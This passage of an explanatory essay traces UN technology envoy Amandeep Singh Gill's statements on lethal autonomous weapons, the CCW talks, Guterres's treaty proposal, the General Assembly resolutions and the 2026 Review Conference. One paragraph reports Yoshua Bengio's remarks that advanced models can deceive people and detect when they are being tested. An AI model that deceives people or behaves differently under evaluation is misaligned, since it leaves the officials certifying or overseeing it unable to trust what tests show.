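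After he left the chair, Gill was free to take a position on a ban but did not. In the UN Chronicle he mentioned a pre-emptive ban only as one of the ideas on which views still differed. In a footnote to the 2020 article, he cited Guterres's call for a ban without comment.

Gill was publicly neutral on a ban while he was chair, and afterwards he favoured agreeing on principles before binding rules. Nothing in the record shows that he opposed a ban. His expectation of "binding norms" does not show that he privately supported one either, because those norms could as easily be a duty to keep weapons under human control.

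Gill's arguments count against a ban that would define the forbidden weapons by their technical features and send inspectors to look for them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was not asking for such a ban. Its briefing for the April 2018 session described LAWS as systems that identify, select and apply force to targets without meaningful human control. A ban in those terms would be as technology-neutral as anything Gill proposed, but just as hard to verify.

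### The case for an immediate ban

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign, had told the Group in November 2017, when Gill was chairing it, that the CCW was failing to treat the matter as urgent and that the consequences could be catastrophic. States had proposed a political declaration, best practices, guidelines, a code of conduct and better weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch said some of these might be useful but that they were clearly inadequate. It said they all seemed to assume that countries would pursue LAWS, and that they would all slow progress towards "the only real solution: a preemptive ban".

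The organisation did not reject Gill's idea of action at several levels. It said the Campaign had worked that way since 2013, and that no other approach would bring about a ban. Thousands of scientists and AI experts had signed an open letter calling for a ban, more than a hundred founders of AI companies had urged the CCW to act, and several countries had legislative initiatives. The organisation said progress was slow only at the international level. It saw industry and national governments as sources of pressure on states to conclude a treaty, while Gill also saw them as regulators in their own right.

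Human Rights Watch also wanted governments in the Group to deliberate with one another instead of questioning academics as if in a "graduate seminar". It asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018, a formal mandate to negotiate by the end of that year, and, by the end of 2019, a sixth protocol banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

The criticism that measures short of a ban assume the weapons will be used is only partly fair. A code of conduct for using LAWS does assume this, but a weapons review can end in a refusal, and Gill wanted reviews that would. The criticism that such measures delay a treaty is stronger, because the Group had few meeting days and could not use the same time to work on both a code and a treaty. A government could also cite the code as evidence that it had acted. Gill answered that states which can't yet agree on a treaty can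 still agree on something and build on it later.

### What the consensus rule did to both plans

States missed every deadline that Human Rights Watch had set, and the principles have not led to binding rules. Support for new law did grow. Wareham's April 2018 report lists 32 states that wanted to negotiate it, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 98 midway through the November 2026 Review Conference. But the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

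These events fit the warning about delay, but they don't prove that the lesser measures caused the delay. Five states had rejected new law in April 2018, four months before the Group adopted any principles. Their refusal, together with the consensus rule, is enough to explain why no treaty followed. Human Rights Watch's own plan depended on the same rule, since a sixth protocol would have needed the consent of Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch was right, though, that governments could live with lesser measures indefinitely. Gill's sequence included no step that would oblige a reluctant state to move from principles to law, and eight years of talks after August 2018 did not add one.

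Gill kept defending consensus after he became envoy. In Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), he conceded that consensus makes the UN slow but called this "a tradeoff that we must embrace", because discussions among a few like-minded countries leave the others behind. This is a good argument for including every country, but it doesn't show that each one needs a veto. The General Assembly includes every UN member and can adopt resolutions by majority vote, although those resolutions can't bind states to a ban.

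## What has Gill said about autonomous weapons as the UN's technology envoy?

Gill has said fairly little about autonomous weapons since he became envoy in July 2022. He has said that machines should not decide on their own who lives and who dies, and that diplomats need to move faster. He has also passed on Guterres's call for a ban, but in his known remarks he has not argued for a treaty himself.

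### A job that leaves out weapons

His job partly explains this, since the envoy coordinates the UN's work on digital technology, from internet access to the governance of civilian AI, while UNODA supports the talks on LAWS. In February 2023 the ethicist Wendell Wallach asked Gill on a Carnegie Council podcast whether Russia's conduct in Ukraine had made effective rules on these weapons impossible. Gill replied that "military issues and security issues are no longer my remit". He added only that professional armed forces everywhere have an interest in upholding IHL, and that this made IHL a sound basis for the talks.

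Gill had been more forthcoming earlier in the conversation, when Wallach asked how far states had come towards binding rules. He first said that Guterres had been clear since 2018 that machines should not have "decision-making power over life and death". He then said he believed that "time is of the essence" and that the talks had to produce "actions and outcomes", because the world already had enough risks of escalation. He didn't say whether the outcome should be a treaty.

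Gill still thought the Group had been right to start with principles: "you get what you can and then you build on top of that." He thought states that went straight to a treaty might agree only on terms too weak to matter. A couple of years after the Group adopted the guiding principles, he took part in a review by the engineers' association IEEE, which found that armed forces were referring to them. But he conceded that, apart from the weapons reviews some countries carry out, there was no way to check whether armed forces followed the principles. He warned that people would tire of principles that were never put into practice.

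He again asked for a place where countries could compare their experience, and drew a parallel with medicine. A diagnostic program that keeps learning will perform differently over time, so a regulator has to decide when it needs a new certificate. Weapons software raises the same problem, but no international body regulates it the way a national drug regulator oversees medicines.

### Guterres's call for a treaty

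Guterres has been much more specific. In July 2023 he urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit LAWS that work without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Under this two-tier approach, a drone that hunts people without human control would be banned, while an air-defence gun under close supervision could remain lawful, subject to rules.

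His language often sounds broader than the proposal. In May 2025 he told an informal UN meeting in New York, "There is no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world" (UN News, *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*, 2025). In September he told the Security Council that he wanted a ban on such weapons "operating without human control", and a binding instrument "by next year" (UN News, 2025). Without the qualification about human control, the ban would cover some weapons that armies have used for decades.

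Many governments and campaigners want a similar treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating one that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and many governments would also prohibit weapons that target people, even if a human kept some control over them. They would require meaningful human control over every weapon that isn't prohibited.

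The UN and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons in August 2026. According to AP's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), they warned that "the risks have intensified" but did not seek a blanket ban. Neither organisation had confirmed any use of these weapons in battle, although the New York Times reported that month on the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

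### Whether Gill has repeated the call

Gill came closest to calling for a ban himself in *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*, an NDTV interview before India's AI summit of February 2026. Asked about an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, he thought the world wasn't ready for one. But he suggested that "niche applications like lethal autonomous weapons" might be different, and noted that Guterres had called for a ban. He said that people had developed the relevant principles and laws over centuries, and that new technology should not destroy that ethos.

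The interviewer then asked whether autonomous systems should be allowed to decide who lives or dies on the battlefield. "Yes, they should be avoided," Gill said, explaining that he meant weapons that make those decisions without any human involvement. This is the clearest judgement he has given in his own voice. It goes further than his refusal in 2018 to favour any option, but "avoided" is milder than "prohibited", and a state could avoid a weapon as a matter of policy without signing anything. NDTV ran the interview under the headline "A Ban on All Killer Robots", which is the channel's wording and goes beyond what Guterres has proposed.

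Gill also recalled the 2026 deadline at ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. The evidence for this speech is weaker because it comes from SİA's *AI growth could lead to dangerously autonomous weapons, UN official warns*, an undated Azerbaijani report that draws on the Russian state agency TASS and only paraphrases him. According to the report, he warned of weapons with unacceptable levels of autonomy and asked governments to keep the military personnel who select targets accountable. The report also places negotiations on a ban partly in the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Either Gill or the reporters made a mistake here, since the commission is a group of experts who make recommendations to states.

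In October 2026, five weeks before the CCW's Review Conference, Gill attended a digital forum in Moscow and spoke to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) quotes him on the Martens clause, which applies the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience where existing law has gaps. The clause is named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Gill said that powerful technologies, whether nuclear, biological or chemical, make humanitarian considerations and taboos prominent. He called for human control, responsibility and accountability in the use of AI, and said that commanders answer for their actions and for compliance with IHL.

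The Martens clause can support opposite conclusions. Campaigners have argued that weapons which kill without human judgement offend public conscience, so states should ban them. A government that wants no new law can reply that the clause already fills any gap. In the remarks quoted in the news report, Gill neither favours one of these readings nor calls for a treaty. The introduction to Kommersant's longer interview, *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026), summarises him as saying that states can rely on existing international norms and humanitarian law, including in military matters. That is compatible with Guterres's position, because existing law applies whether or not states add to it. But a reader in Moscow could easily have taken it as support for Russia's view that existing law is enough.

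Gill has therefore repeated the principle behind Guterres's proposal and reported the proposal itself, but his known remarks do not mention its two-tier design. He might have thought it unnecessary to restate the details of a policy that belongs to his superior and another UN office.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

While the CCW talks continued in Geneva, the General Assembly in New York, where no country has a veto, adopted three resolutions on LAWS.

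| Resolution | Vote | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | Pressure on the Group to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |

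The consultations opened the subject to countries outside the CCW. Klare (2024) explained in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that non-governmental organisations would also take part, and that the agenda would include the dangers of the weapons and possible controls. Delegations from 96 countries attended in May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, they also discussed the use of such weapons by police, which lies outside the law of armed conflict. But the consultations could not produce a treaty, and the 2025 resolution sent the main work back to the Group.

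The number of votes in favour changed little after 2024, but the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, opposed the third. Russia voted against all three, so two of the largest military powers now opposed even a non-binding text that looked ahead to negotiations. India voted against the 2023 resolution, but Gill no longer represented India, so its vote is not evidence of his own views.

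Gill is not known to have commented on any of these three resolutions. In a July 2024 interview for TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he praised two others, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Each country had supported the other's text, and the Assembly had adopted both by consensus. Gill saw in this a chance to avoid a Cold War over AI. But both resolutions dealt with civilian AI, on which rivals can agree more easily.

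In the same interview he said that the traditional arms control toolkit of treaties and confidence-building measures "falls short" for AI, and that "negotiating hard norms is tough these days". He still wanted a mix of binding and voluntary norms, as he had in 2020. Swissinfo's *‘If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy’* reports that he also held this view when he took office. But by 2024 he was also warning that purely voluntary commitments widen the accountability gap. He was discussing AI in general, so these remarks don't establish what rules he wanted for LAWS.

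### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The Assembly has a separate set of resolutions on AI in the military domain. These cover more than autonomous weapons, because armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and advise commanders. In the first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly asked states for their views. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised the replies, including the opportunities and challenges that governments saw. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* noted that the Netherlands then tabled a follow-on draft. Governments held exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026.

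Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on the subject grew in breadth and depth during 2025. But NDTV reported that India's delegate at the Geneva exchanges warned of a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rulebooks, and said that informal initiatives should reinforce established UN processes instead of replacing them. Gill had likewise preferred UN forums to small groups of like-minded countries.

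His own warnings as envoy often concern this wider subject. In a keynote by video link to a Seattle University conference on 15 May 2026, he said that AI risked "lowering the threshold of conflict" and "confusing accountability under international humanitarian law". He also feared "escalation ladders that we cannot control" (GeekWire, 2026). He had named the same dangers in his 2019 and 2020 articles. An AI system that only recommends targets could cause all three, so a treaty on LAWS would address just part of what worried him.

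### UN bodies limited to civilian AI

Gill's office helps run two new UN bodies on AI. The General Assembly resolution that created them in August 2025 limits both to the non-military domain. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on the technology. Guterres told reporters that Gill would coordinate its secretariat, according to a United Nations transcript. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

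The limit probably made both bodies easier to create, since governments did not have to open their military programmes to scientists or to each other. It is also hard to maintain. Common Dreams quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, on evidence that advanced models can deceive people and detect when they are being tested. Officials certifying a weapon that contains such a model would need to know this, because the weapon's good behaviour in a trial would be poor evidence of how it would behave in war. The panel can study the problem in civilian systems, but its mandate doesn't extend to advising those officials.

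Guterres renewed his call for action on LAWS when the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, although the meeting was devoted to civilian uses, as Pax Christi observed. Gill's widely quoted remark from the event, which appears in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, was that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". He was talking about who takes part in decisions on AI, not weapons. No public comment by Gill on the exclusion of military AI has come to light.

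### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was the last realistic chance to meet Guterres's deadline, or at least to begin negotiations before it passed. In a video message to the opening on 16 November, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and to stop the spread of "these merciless weapons", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

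States decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than negotiate one, and Løvold noted that neither its content nor its legal status was settled. The Group will keep drafting until 2028 and will also recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞. That question divided the conference, and it now goes back to a body in which every member has the same veto. A later CCW meeting could still adopt the text as a protocol, but Løvold expected opponents to have more chances to delay.

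Supporters of a treaty sharply criticized the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, said that armed forces were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. The new mandate does refer to an instrument, however, and the Group now has two more years to write one. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether Russia and the United States drop their 2026 objections by 2028.

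Gill is not known to have commented publicly on the outcome. Løvold concluded that consensus had reduced broad support for new law to a non-binding lowest common denominator. Gill had feared a similar result from a rushed treaty.
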